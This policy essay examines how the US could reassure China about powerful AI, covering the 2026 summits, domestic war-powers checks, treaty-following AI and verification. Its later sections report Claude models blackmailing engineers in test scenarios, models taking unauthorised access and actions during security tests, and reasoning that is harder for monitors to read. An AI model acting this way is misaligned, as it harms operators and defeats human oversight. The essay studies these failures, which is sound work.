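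*Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written shortly before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, proposes a more immediate shared gain. In exchange for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use the company's then newly announced model, Mythos, to check the code of some of China's most important companies. Mythos is unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software.

Talks also create the contacts and channels governments need to negotiate stronger commitments. They can help American officials judge whether Chinese leaders believe their assurances or are considering an attack. They also partly address the type shift problem, since each new administration can repeat the assurance and China can notice if one stops.

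### Why a private assurance proves little

Cheap talk works well when nobody gains from lying. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can settle who goes first with a wave, because neither wants a crash. But in the signalling game, an aggressive United States would sacrifice up to 70 points to be believed, so it would almost certainly be willing to make a reassuring speech.

Higher stakes also give an aggressive government more reason to keep its statements consistent. If it never contradicted itself, the 90 percent and the 50 percent in the example above would both become 100 percent. Chinese leaders would then learn nothing from the promise or from the five years of consistency.

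A private assurance is even weaker than a public one. Voters and other governments never hear it, so they can't punish a president for breaking it, and only a few officials have to keep their accounts consistent. Leaders may speak more frankly in private, but the listener can't be sure whether they are being frank or are just good at deception.

The state receiving assurances may also be insincere. Chinese leaders who were planning an attack would want to seem reassured, so a warm reply would be weak evidence that American assurances had worked. Patell and Guest warn that the American government might not discover that its assurances had failed until it was too late.

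*Before parity* is more pessimistic about timing. It draws on the history of nuclear weapons, with China in the Soviet Union's place, to argue that credible talks about controlling AI will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. If that is right, talks would start to work only after the most dangerous period had passed. The essay still recommends narrower agreements in the meantime. For instance, both countries would refrain from targeting civilian infrastructure, and China would commit to the same restraint as the United States if a Chinese model pulled ahead.

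### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their May meeting in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The centre has worked with Brookings since 2019, in what diplomats call "Track II" contacts between unofficial experts.

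Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry then announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, although officials had already held one in Switzerland under President Biden.

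Xi made a state visit to Washington the same week, and each government published a list of results, the American one in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who said the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

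Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. But neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention military decisions.

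The two governments' versions differ in several places. The September wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | "AI" |
| Next exchange in the dialogue | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
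| Human control, after Shenzhen | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI (Bessent, on television) | AI always remains under human control (Xi, in the official account) |

The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Within a day, China published an English text that used "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial, but if the governments can describe such a simple agreement differently, they could easily do the same with a promise about sovereignty.

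The incident channel has a bigger gap. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House didn't define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A working channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Chinese leaders would have wanted to know quickly whether the American government had ordered it. But the channel would reveal little about what the United States would do with a decisive advantage.

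Bessent's description of the Shenzhen understanding is also imprecise. He spoke first of humans being involved in "any military decisions", then of forbidding AI to act on its own in "major military actions". The second version would allow AI to act on its own in smaller operations. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

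A 2024 agreement covers far fewer military decisions than the Shenzhen version, but it is in writing. Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that November that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had declined to sign a similar but non-binding pledge that 60 of the 100 countries present adopted (GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*). Before the May 2026 summit, Chinese analysts thought the two countries might add detail to the Lima understanding, the South China Morning Post reported.

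Even a precise, written rule on human control would not amount to restraint, because it would determine who makes a decision without limiting what they may decide. A president could personally approve an AI-designed attack to disarm China and still comply fully with the rule.

### Signals that point the other way

Some American statements and actions in 2026 could also make reassurance harder. On the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the US Justice Department. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but warned against letting it "drift toward global governance". At Shenzhen, Trump again rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Roytburg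 concludes that the administration's public posture doesn't fully match its private diplomacy. To a Chinese analyst, this inconsistency is the opposite of the five consistent years in the example above.

The administration's National Security Strategy, published in late 2025, sets the goal that American technology and standards should lead the world, particularly in AI. This goal gives a nervous rival no reason to think the United States would stop short of a decisive advantage, even though a country can lead without harming others.

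Chip controls may matter more, because they affect how long China would remain vulnerable. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Loosening the controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the disputes the meeting left open. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test relations.

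A promise not to trample China would not forbid any of this. But in the earlier example, where the risk of trampling is 5 percent a year, controls that extended the time China needs to catch up from four years to eight would raise the total risk from 19 to 34 percent. That is well above the 20 percent China tolerates in the most demanding case.

Bessent defended the American lead as protection against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. He noted that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it was building its own supply, so a ban on H200s would probably do China little harm for now. He also guessed that China was "many years behind". That estimate is less reassuring for Chinese leaders, because it implies that they may have to rely on American goodwill for a long time.

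### What Beijing fears and what it has pledged

In its official accounts of the 2026 summits, China asks for respect, fairness and reciprocity, and for human control of AI. The accounts don't mention a fear of being overpowered. The clearer complaint is about access to technology. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. One founding member, Pakistan, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

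Both presidents have also adopted the goal of a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", which Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes as a new vision from the Beijing summit. In nuclear strategy, stability usually means that neither side could gain by striking first, and a decisive American advantage would destroy it. But Chinese officials apply the phrase to the whole relationship, including trade and drug enforcement, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the two governments define it differently.

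An older document, the Chinese government's December 2021 position paper on military AI, comes closer to addressing the fear of being overpowered. It urged all countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. This is more an appeal to all countries than a promise by China, and the paper doesn't define when an advantage becomes absolute. But it does show that Chinese officials were already thinking about the danger of one country using AI to overpower others.

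The near-silence since then is hard to interpret. Chinese leaders may agree with the experts described earlier who expect a long and gradual contest. Or they may be frightened and unwilling to admit it, since an admission could invite American pressure. *Before parity*, an outside analysis, argues that China's incentive to sabotage American AI grows as it feels further behind. American officials can't tell which is true from public statements, so asking Chinese officials directly would be one of the best uses of a regular dialogue.

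### Officials with a record of restraint

The United States could also change its own institutions. The American rules described below were in force when Patell and Guest published their paper in February 2026, except where a later or separate law is mentioned.

The president nominates the most senior defence officials and the Senate confirms them, but no rule requires them to have a record of restraint. Patell and Guest suggest choosing people whose careers show that they care about other countries' sovereignty. They think this matters most for the officials who oversee special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive weapons and technologies. These officials include the under secretaries for research, acquisition, policy and intelligence.

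Chinese analysts could study a nominee's speeches and Senate testimony, but they couldn't see the nominee's private convictions, and a president can dismiss an official who objects. In November, after he and the commerce secretary had disagreed over chips, Bessent described the administration's officials as "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". If so, an official's caution protects China only while the president shares it.

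### Secret weapons programmes

An AI-designed weapon that could threaten China's survival would probably begin in a special access programme. The Pentagon normally reports on these programmes to the congressional defence committees. But the defence secretary can leave some information out of a report and share it with only a few people, mainly the chair and the most senior opposition member of each relevant committee.

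The Pentagon could stop using such waivers for AI-derived weapons, or Congress could forbid them. Patell and Guest also suggest a public commitment to use these weapons only in response to aggression, and a diplomatic role for the under secretary for policy, who helps to oversee the programmes.

A defence secretary could easily reverse a policy. A law would last longer, but lawyers would have to decide which weapons count as "AI-derived" once engineers use AI to design almost everything. The government might also move a programme to an intelligence agency, where the Pentagon's rules would not apply.

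China could read the new rule but not the reports, so it would know that more members of Congress could object to a dangerous programme, but not whether one existed. The change might even alarm Chinese leaders by suggesting that the United States expected to have AI superweapons soon. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs that risk, because a new reporting rule is only weak evidence that the United States will soon gain a decisive advantage.

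### Consulting Congress before a first strike

Patell and Guest use "first strike" to mean any surprise attack, nuclear or not, that is meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used limited force on their own authority. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and normally to end the hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves.

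Presidents have found ways round even these limits. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", and the first Trump administration argued that its 2018 strikes in Syria were too small to be a war in the constitutional sense. The second Trump administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, partly because it was helping another country defend itself. A future president could use the same argument to justify an attack on China as the defence of an ally.

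Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state. Members have introduced broader reforms at least three times, in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but Congress enacted none of them. The 2023 bill would have given Congress more authority over starting wars. Patell and Guest think broader reforms like these are less likely to pass than a duty to consult alone.

The 2014 bill applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It would not have covered an AI-run cyberattack that disabled China's nuclear command system in an afternoon, and such an attack might not involve any soldiers. To cover attacks like this, Congress would have to define a first strike by its purpose or effect instead of its length.

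A requirement to consult Congress also would not require the president to get its consent. A president could telephone a few congressional leaders an hour before an attack, hear their objections and go ahead. China would know about the law but would not see the call. Requiring a public vote would protect China much better, because the debate would warn it. But that warning would give a president who needed surprise the strongest motive to ignore the requirement, and American courts have usually declined to rule on disputes over war powers, so the law would mainly make a first strike politically riskier.

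### Gaps in covert-action reporting

A president could also try to overpower China secretly, for example by using AI to bring down its government through sabotage and false information. Under American law, an operation abroad is "covert action" if the government intends to hide its role. The president must normally notify the intelligence committees of Congress within 48 hours of approving such an operation and before it begins.

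There are three exceptions. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only the "Gang of Eight", the two parties' leaders in each house and on each intelligence committee. After 180 days, the president can keep the information within that group by stating that the circumstances still apply. The president can also give no advance notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion". The White House and Congress have long disagreed about what that phrase means. Patell and Guest think these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

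Congress could set a fixed number of days for notice of covert action instead of requiring "timely" notice, abolish the 180-day extension, and require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation might amount to the use of force. The committees still could not veto an operation. The definition of covert action also excludes traditional military activities, which since 2018 have included secret military cyber operations under American law. A reform that covered only covert action would therefore miss one of the most likely forms of an AI attack.

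Covert-action reform gives a rival even less to observe than the other measures do. Chinese intelligence might learn that the reporting deadline had changed to ten days, but without a source inside the committees, it could not learn whether the president was meeting the deadline or what the notices contained.

### A no-first-strike order

The United States has no general policy against striking first. A president could create one in a National Security Memorandum, or the Pentagon could add one to the standing rules that tell commanders when they may use force. Patell and Guest also mention the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but they warn that changing it could speed up the race by suggesting that the government knew of new AI capabilities.

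A public order would let Chinese leaders know exactly what the United States had promised, which none of the other measures does. The military could also build the order into its training and planning, so that a sudden change of policy would surprise many officers and perhaps lead some to object. Its main weakness is that the president who signs it, or the next one, can withdraw it without asking Congress, and perhaps without telling anyone. The order would also presumably allow self-defence, and governments that attack first often claim to be defending themselves.

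The United States already has a committee that could propose such a rule. The annual defence law that Trump signed in December 2025 tells the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose duties include recommending guardrails against the misuse of advanced AI. The law doesn't require the committee to address sovereignty or first strikes, but Patell and Guest see an opportunity for it to do so.

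### How far the measures add up

Patell and Guest expect none of these measures to be enough alone, but hope that several together might be. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that the United States would trample them, and each of the five domestic measures cuts that chance by a tenth. If the measures work independently, the chance falls to about 30 percent. That would be enough to prevent an attack in the decision rule's second case, where the limit is 40 percent, but not in the first, where it is 20 percent.

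The measures probably tend to fail together. A president determined to ignore the duty to consult Congress would also dismiss cautious officials, withdraw the no-first-strike order and use every exception in the reporting rules. In the worst case, all five measures would prevent little more than one alone, and the chance would stay near 45 percent. They would do more against a president who was merely tempted, since each gives somebody another opportunity to object.

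### Chinese counterparts

If China had the advantage, few of these measures would work. Xi could promote cautious generals, but foreigners know far less about the views of Chinese officers than about those of American nominees. China's constitution lets the National People's Congress decide on war and peace, yet the Communist Party controls the legislature, so a duty to consult it would not reassure other countries. China also has no independent committees that receive reports on secret weapons or covert operations. It could create them by law, but outsiders would doubt that their members were free to object.

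China's closest counterpart to a no-first-strike order is its promise, in place since its first nuclear test in 1964, never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The United States has never made that promise. China could extend it to cover any attack, nuclear or not, that aimed to destroy another country's ability to retaliate. Foreign governments would probably judge the extended promise as they have judged the nuclear one, more by China's forces than by its words. They found the nuclear promise easier to believe when China had a small arsenal and stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, because it then had little ability to strike first.

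## Limits built into AI systems, and whether a rival could check them

Laws and diplomatic assurances would still leave an American president with AI that could overpower China. Patell and Guest also consider a *foreclosure guarantee*, a step a state takes now to make it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to trample its rivals later. This would avoid both the power shift problem and the type shift problem, because a state with no means of attack cannot trample anyone, however rich it becomes and whoever leads it. Patell and Guest think a rival who was confident of such a guarantee would be completely reassured.

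AI systems could provide the guarantee in two ways. First, the AI could lack the dangerous ability. It might write software and diagnose diseases better than any expert but be useless for designing weapons. This would lower q in the decision rule, the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage. Second, the AI could have the ability but refuse to use it, even when its operator orders it to. For example, it would refuse to help an American general plan a disarming strike on China. A reliable refusal would lower t, the chance that the United States uses a decisive advantage to trample China.

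The first kind takes deliberate work, because dangerous abilities tend to come with general ability. A system that is excellent at physics, programming and engineering will probably be good at designing weapons even if nobody trained it for that. Its developers would have to find that ability and suppress it without ruining its other abilities.

### Respect for sovereignty as a training goal

A *model specification* is a document in which a developer describes how its AI should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. The developer trains the model to follow the document, for instance by having people or another AI rate the model's answers and adjusting the model to make higher-rated answers more likely.

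Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. The United States already pledged this in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China, so the addition would not require a new foreign policy. They think it would send a useful signal even if Americans could easily bypass it. Congress could strengthen the signal by requiring the text by law, since removing it would then take a public vote.

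But a rival can learn little from a commercial chatbot's published specification about a version that runs on a classified military network. The Pentagon has also been asking for models that rarely refuse its requests, which is nearly the opposite of what this proposal requires.

### AI that obeys a treaty

A company can rewrite its own specification whenever it likes, whereas neither of two governments can rewrite a treaty alone. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that loyally carry out a government's instructions except where these would breach a particular treaty. It would work roughly like this:

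1. Two governments agree on a text, such as a ban on using AI agents to interfere severely with each other's sovereignty.
2. Each government builds its agents so that the text overrides any instruction.
3. An agent that receives an instruction first spends computing time on whether the goal, or any step towards it, would breach the treaty.
4. It settles unclear points with the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or with special rules and a tribunal that the governments have set up.
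5. It then carries out the instruction or refuses.

The proposal adapts an earlier one, *law-following AI*, in which AI agents refuse illegal orders. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors base the idea on the law governing human agents, who remain responsible for crimes they commit on someone else's behalf. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it only a "plausibly desirable" form of technology. An AI that obeyed only American law might still help to attack China, because American law gives presidents considerable freedom to use force abroad, a gap that a treaty could close.

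*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the models underlying these agents are probabilistic, so they cannot be relied on to apply a treaty as a fixed rule. An agent that judged correctly 99 percent of the time would still let through about 10 of every 1,000 forbidden requests. Such an agent might slow a weapons programme that needed help with thousands of tasks, but it would not be a guarantee. Maas and Olasunkanmi also deal only with agents deployed by governments, not private companies, so a government might be able to get forbidden work done by a contractor.

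### Limits in the chips

Patell and Guest cite a 2025 proposal by Aarne and Petrie for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEGs, which would fit AI chips with tamper-resistant devices. These devices would check what the chips are doing against a set of rules and could block work that breaks the rules. One rule might stop the chips from running any model unless a test had shown that it was bad at weapons design. The hardware might also help keep two countries' AI capabilities balanced.

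Hardware would enforce the rule regardless of what the model learned in training. But a device on a chip can check only what engineers know how to measure, such as which model is running or how much computing it uses. It cannot distinguish a calculation about radar echoes that will help rescue a ship from one that will help destroy a missile launcher. Developing the technology might also take several years.

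### A request that serves both defence and attack

The US military might ask an AI for better software that combines radar and infrared satellite images to track mobile missile launchers, saying that it is for missile defence. Knowing where a launcher is would let the military point its sensors there and spot a missile soon after launch, but it would also let American bombers target the launcher in a first strike.

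| Type of limit | Probable result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The AI cannot write the software | It may also be unable to help track ships or wildfires, which requires similar mathematics |
| Sovereignty in the specification | The AI helps, because defence is legitimate | A government planning an attack would give the same reason |
| Treaty that bans preparing a first strike | The AI has to guess the purpose | It may guess wrong |
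| Treaty that bans tracking the other country's launchers | The AI refuses to track Chinese launchers | Software for tracking North Korean launchers might work on Chinese ones too |
| Rule in the chips | An approved model writes the software | The chips have no information about its purpose |

Refusing all such requests would leave the United States more exposed to North Korean missiles, while granting them all would leave China unprotected. The AI would often know less than this example assumes, because large engineering projects divide up the work. It might be asked only how to match blurry images, with no mention of missiles. Even knowing that the purpose was defence would not be enough to decide whether to help, since a missile shield can also support a first strike.

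The clearest rule in the table is the ban on tracking Chinese launchers, because it describes an activity rather than an intention. A long list of such bans might work reasonably well for methods of attack both governments already know, but it could not cover weapons nobody has invented yet, which are the ones a rival would fear most from powerful AI.

### How well trained values carry over

An AI might learn to respect sovereignty in training exercises and still behave differently in a real crisis. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on this problem. It describes work at Anthropic on an earlier fault in its Claude models, which sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer when a fictional scenario gave them a reason to.

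The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the test. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well despite being quite unlike the test. The model trained on this set also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

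In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

A developer who wants an AI to respect sovereignty should therefore teach it the reasons as well as train it to refuse. But even a 3 percent failure rate is high for a promise on which a country's survival depends. The tests also measured whether an AI would cause harm on its own initiative, but a restrained AI would have to refuse orders from its own government, perhaps during a war, when officials could give it good reasons to obey.

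Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found ways to improve models' scores on tests for all ten kinds of bad behaviour it tackled, without making them less capable. This suggests that developers can fix a known fault quickly. But Kutasov and colleagues found that a better score on one test may not carry over to other situations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, also reports that this kind of training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

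Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This is a particular problem for treaty-following AI, because a Chinese inspector could read an agent's legal reasoning and still not know what determined its decision.

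In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in three cases, and in a fourth Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An agent with those faults could persuade itself that a treaty allowed whatever its government wanted. The models were also deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards so that the testers could see what they were capable of. Developers will probably always want such versions for testing, and a rival would have to worry about who else could use them.

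These faults may not be permanent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judges most current models fairly well aligned, meaning they mostly behave as their developers intend. But evhub remains very worried about future models. A guarantee of restraint would have to hold for those models, since they are the ones that might provide a decisive advantage.

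People with full access to a trained model can often remove its safeguards cheaply. The United States would therefore have to show that a model had the right values when China checked it and that nobody had changed it since.

### Inventions and successors

Even an AI whose restraints worked perfectly could invent something that people later used to threaten another country. For example, it might design a cheap radar satellite for climate research, which the military then bought and used with ordinary software to track Chinese missile launchers. The AI would have had no reason to refuse, because nobody had asked it to do anything wrong. Patell and Guest conclude that a guarantee might have to cover every technology the AI helps create. A rule that broad could block much useful science.

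AI also helps to build better AI, so a restrained system might help to create an unrestrained one. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on a successor unless the successor had the same limit, including the rule about successors. But if, to use invented numbers, each generation had a 95 percent chance of passing on the limit intact, the limit would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations. Ten generations might not take long if AI speeds up AI research. The rule would also protect China only from systems that a restrained AI had helped to build, and American engineers might be able to build others without its help.

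### Why a permanent principle is dangerous

An AI that keeps a principle whatever anyone tells it is also hard to correct. Suppose a badly drafted principle makes an American AI treat any help in defending Taiwan as an attack on Chinese sovereignty. Unless its engineers can correct the mistake, the United States must keep an AI that misapplies the country's promise, but if they can, a later president can order them to delete the whole principle.

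The same difficulty applies to faults unrelated to China. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI's goals essential for preventing accidents, and a permanent principle would deliberately weaken that ability. They also warn that a technique for making an AI permanently respect sovereignty could be used to make it permanently loyal to a dictator.

One compromise would be to require both governments' consent for any change. Engineers could then correct mistakes, but a president could not remove the limit alone. But China could also veto repairs to American AI, and might refuse an urgent one or demand something in return. The two governments could limit the veto to the text on sovereignty, though engineers would then need some way to change the rest of the model without affecting that part.

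### What China would have to believe

Such a guarantee could prevent an attack only if Chinese leaders believed that the American systems they know about are limited as promised, and that the United States has no other powerful systems.

Both beliefs matter. To use invented numbers, suppose Chinese leaders are 90 percent sure of the first and 70 percent sure of the second. If the two are independent, they are 63 percent sure that the guarantee is sound, which leaves a 37 percent chance that it has failed. If they also think there is a 50 percent chance that the American government is aggressive, the chance of being trampled after the United States gains an advantage is 18.5 percent, just under the 20 percent they would tolerate in the most demanding case.

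But an aggressive government is the one most likely to cheat. If only aggressive governments cheated, that 37 percent would be the chance of facing a government both aggressive and unrestrained, and therefore the risk of being trampled. Chinese leaders therefore can't judge the technical evidence separately from their view of American intentions.

The second belief is harder to justify than the first. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but has no similarly easy way to prove that it lacks one. They add that nobody can verify an agreement that is only about intentions. This favours guarantees about what a system cannot do, or about how developers train it, over guarantees that a government will use it well.

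The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists three things that would help a country check another's AI: where the chips are, what they are doing, and what the resulting systems can do. Satellites can help locate the chips, because large data centres need a lot of land and power. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying alone could provide reliable, continuous information about the other two, so the country being checked would have to cooperate.

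### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. For systems that a country has declared, inspectors must confirm that the models and their outputs came from the declared work and that they pass the agreed tests. To rule out hidden systems, inspectors must account for everything that known data centres do and look for secret data centres or large numbers of scattered chips. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task inspectors did worst, so even excellent tests of declared models would achieve little if a secret data centre were easy to hide.

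Baker and colleagues propose six fairly independent layers of checking. If fully developed, each layer would cover all four tasks, so one could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chips record what they run, for confidential checking later | A rival may not trust the chips or their maker | Some features exist, but new ones would take several years to spread |
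| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Perhaps several months of focused work |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to see whether the declared work explains all of it | Small jobs could hide in the margin of error | Perhaps several months of focused work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | They fail if the few people who know are loyal | Ready to set up |
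| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully | Possible with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Spies and hackers look for violations | Other countries may not believe the findings | Already in use |

Harack and colleagues estimated the times for chips and devices in July 2025, counting from the start of a serious effort. Several months is their most optimistic estimate for devices outside the chip. They acknowledge that one such scheme, which would record all the traffic in a data centre's network, still raises many questions about cost and time. Baker and colleagues give no dates, but they expect that cheats could get round both the chips and the devices until engineers solve a long list of problems.

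Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not have verified rules on what data centres compute in 2025, but that a few years of intense work would probably make this possible. They estimate that rules on AI in weapons would remain difficult to verify even after five years, so limits built into weapons would be among the hardest to check.

If powerful AI arrived within a year or two, China might have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and its own spies. If each of these three layers independently had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret American project, a figure chosen only for illustration, China would have about a 66 percent chance of finding out. With all six layers at the same odds, the chance would rise to about 88 percent. But a well-run secret project might defeat several layers together, for instance by employing very few people and keeping them away from foreigners.

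### Small projects and missing chips

A country has a limited number of chips, so the more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for secret work. But there are so many chips that even a small error could leave enough for a large secret project. If the United States had ten million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 95 percent of them, half a million would remain unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues count anything that uses thousands of chips for several months as large-scale, and report that leading AI development was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

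Their proposals are also designed for large projects. Training a powerful model takes enormous computing power, but a government might need much less to ask a finished model one dangerous question. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even small-scale use of AI might be dangerous. They think that chip features and network taps might catch such use, but that power meters and whistleblowers probably would not. The layers that China could use soonest are therefore poorly suited to finding a small team using an existing model to plan a first strike.

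Inspectors would also need a good test. Baker and colleagues explain how to confirm that a model has certain measurable properties, but leave open which properties would make it safe. A model might pass a thousand test questions about Chinese sovereignty and still fail on an important one. If a model was supposed to be unable to design a weapon, inspectors would have to find out whether it really lacked that ability or had only performed badly during the test.

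### How checking exposes secrets

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need unusual, recognisable facilities that have few other uses. But military and civilian AI are closely mixed and often work the same way. An inspector who wanted to rule out military uses would therefore have to look deep into a country's armed forces and economy, and would learn secrets by doing so.

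Harack and colleagues give examples of governments that resisted inspection for this reason. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and foreign powers would use this against him. The Biological Weapons Convention lacks inspections partly because inspectors might have needed access to civilian biotechnology companies' trade secrets.

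Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might learn how to build better AI or find an American military weakness. If they learned enough to help China catch up, China might be less afraid of being overpowered, but American leaders would be unlikely to welcome it. The inspections could also endanger China. To test whether an American AI would help find Chinese submarines, Chinese experts might have to ask it about the methods that worried them most, and so reveal where the submarines were vulnerable.

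Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They imagine an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Inspectors could then examine military systems without looking through everything else. Companies might join to earn higher prices from governments and to keep access to valuable markets.

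That would help with ordinary arms control but would do less to support a promise of restraint. A civilian AI might invent the decisive weapon, and a government that planned to cheat could secretly use civilian hardware for military work, so China would still want to know what the civilian data centres were doing.

Harack and colleagues instead propose letting computers do the inspecting, so that nobody has to see the secrets. With American systems under inspection, one version would work as follows:

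1. Hardware in the American data centre makes a kind of digital fingerprint of each model and its data. A fingerprint identifies the original without revealing what is in it.
2. The United States later sends the encrypted model to a neutral data centre, which both countries have helped to build and can monitor.
3. A program there confirms that the model matches its fingerprint.
4. The program runs China's tests on the model without showing the model to China or the tests to the United States.
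5. Only the result leaves the building.

Keeping the tests secret prevents a developer from training a model just to pass them. Before the tests, both countries could read the program that runs them to check that it does nothing else, which nobody can do with a human inspector's memory.

Parts of this already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran jointly inspected code on private data from several organisations. The demonstration relied on *confidential computing*, a set of security features in some leading AI chips. Harack thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models but warns against trusting them with state secrets, because their designers did not build them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

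The chips themselves are also hard to trust. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can fully inspect the structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would therefore find it hard to rule out that an American chip had a hidden feature that produced false fingerprints. Devices outside the chips can use older and simpler technology, so the two countries might be able to make them together. For military computers, whose locations are secret, Harack and colleagues suggest movable data centres that inspectors could monitor without knowing their exact location.

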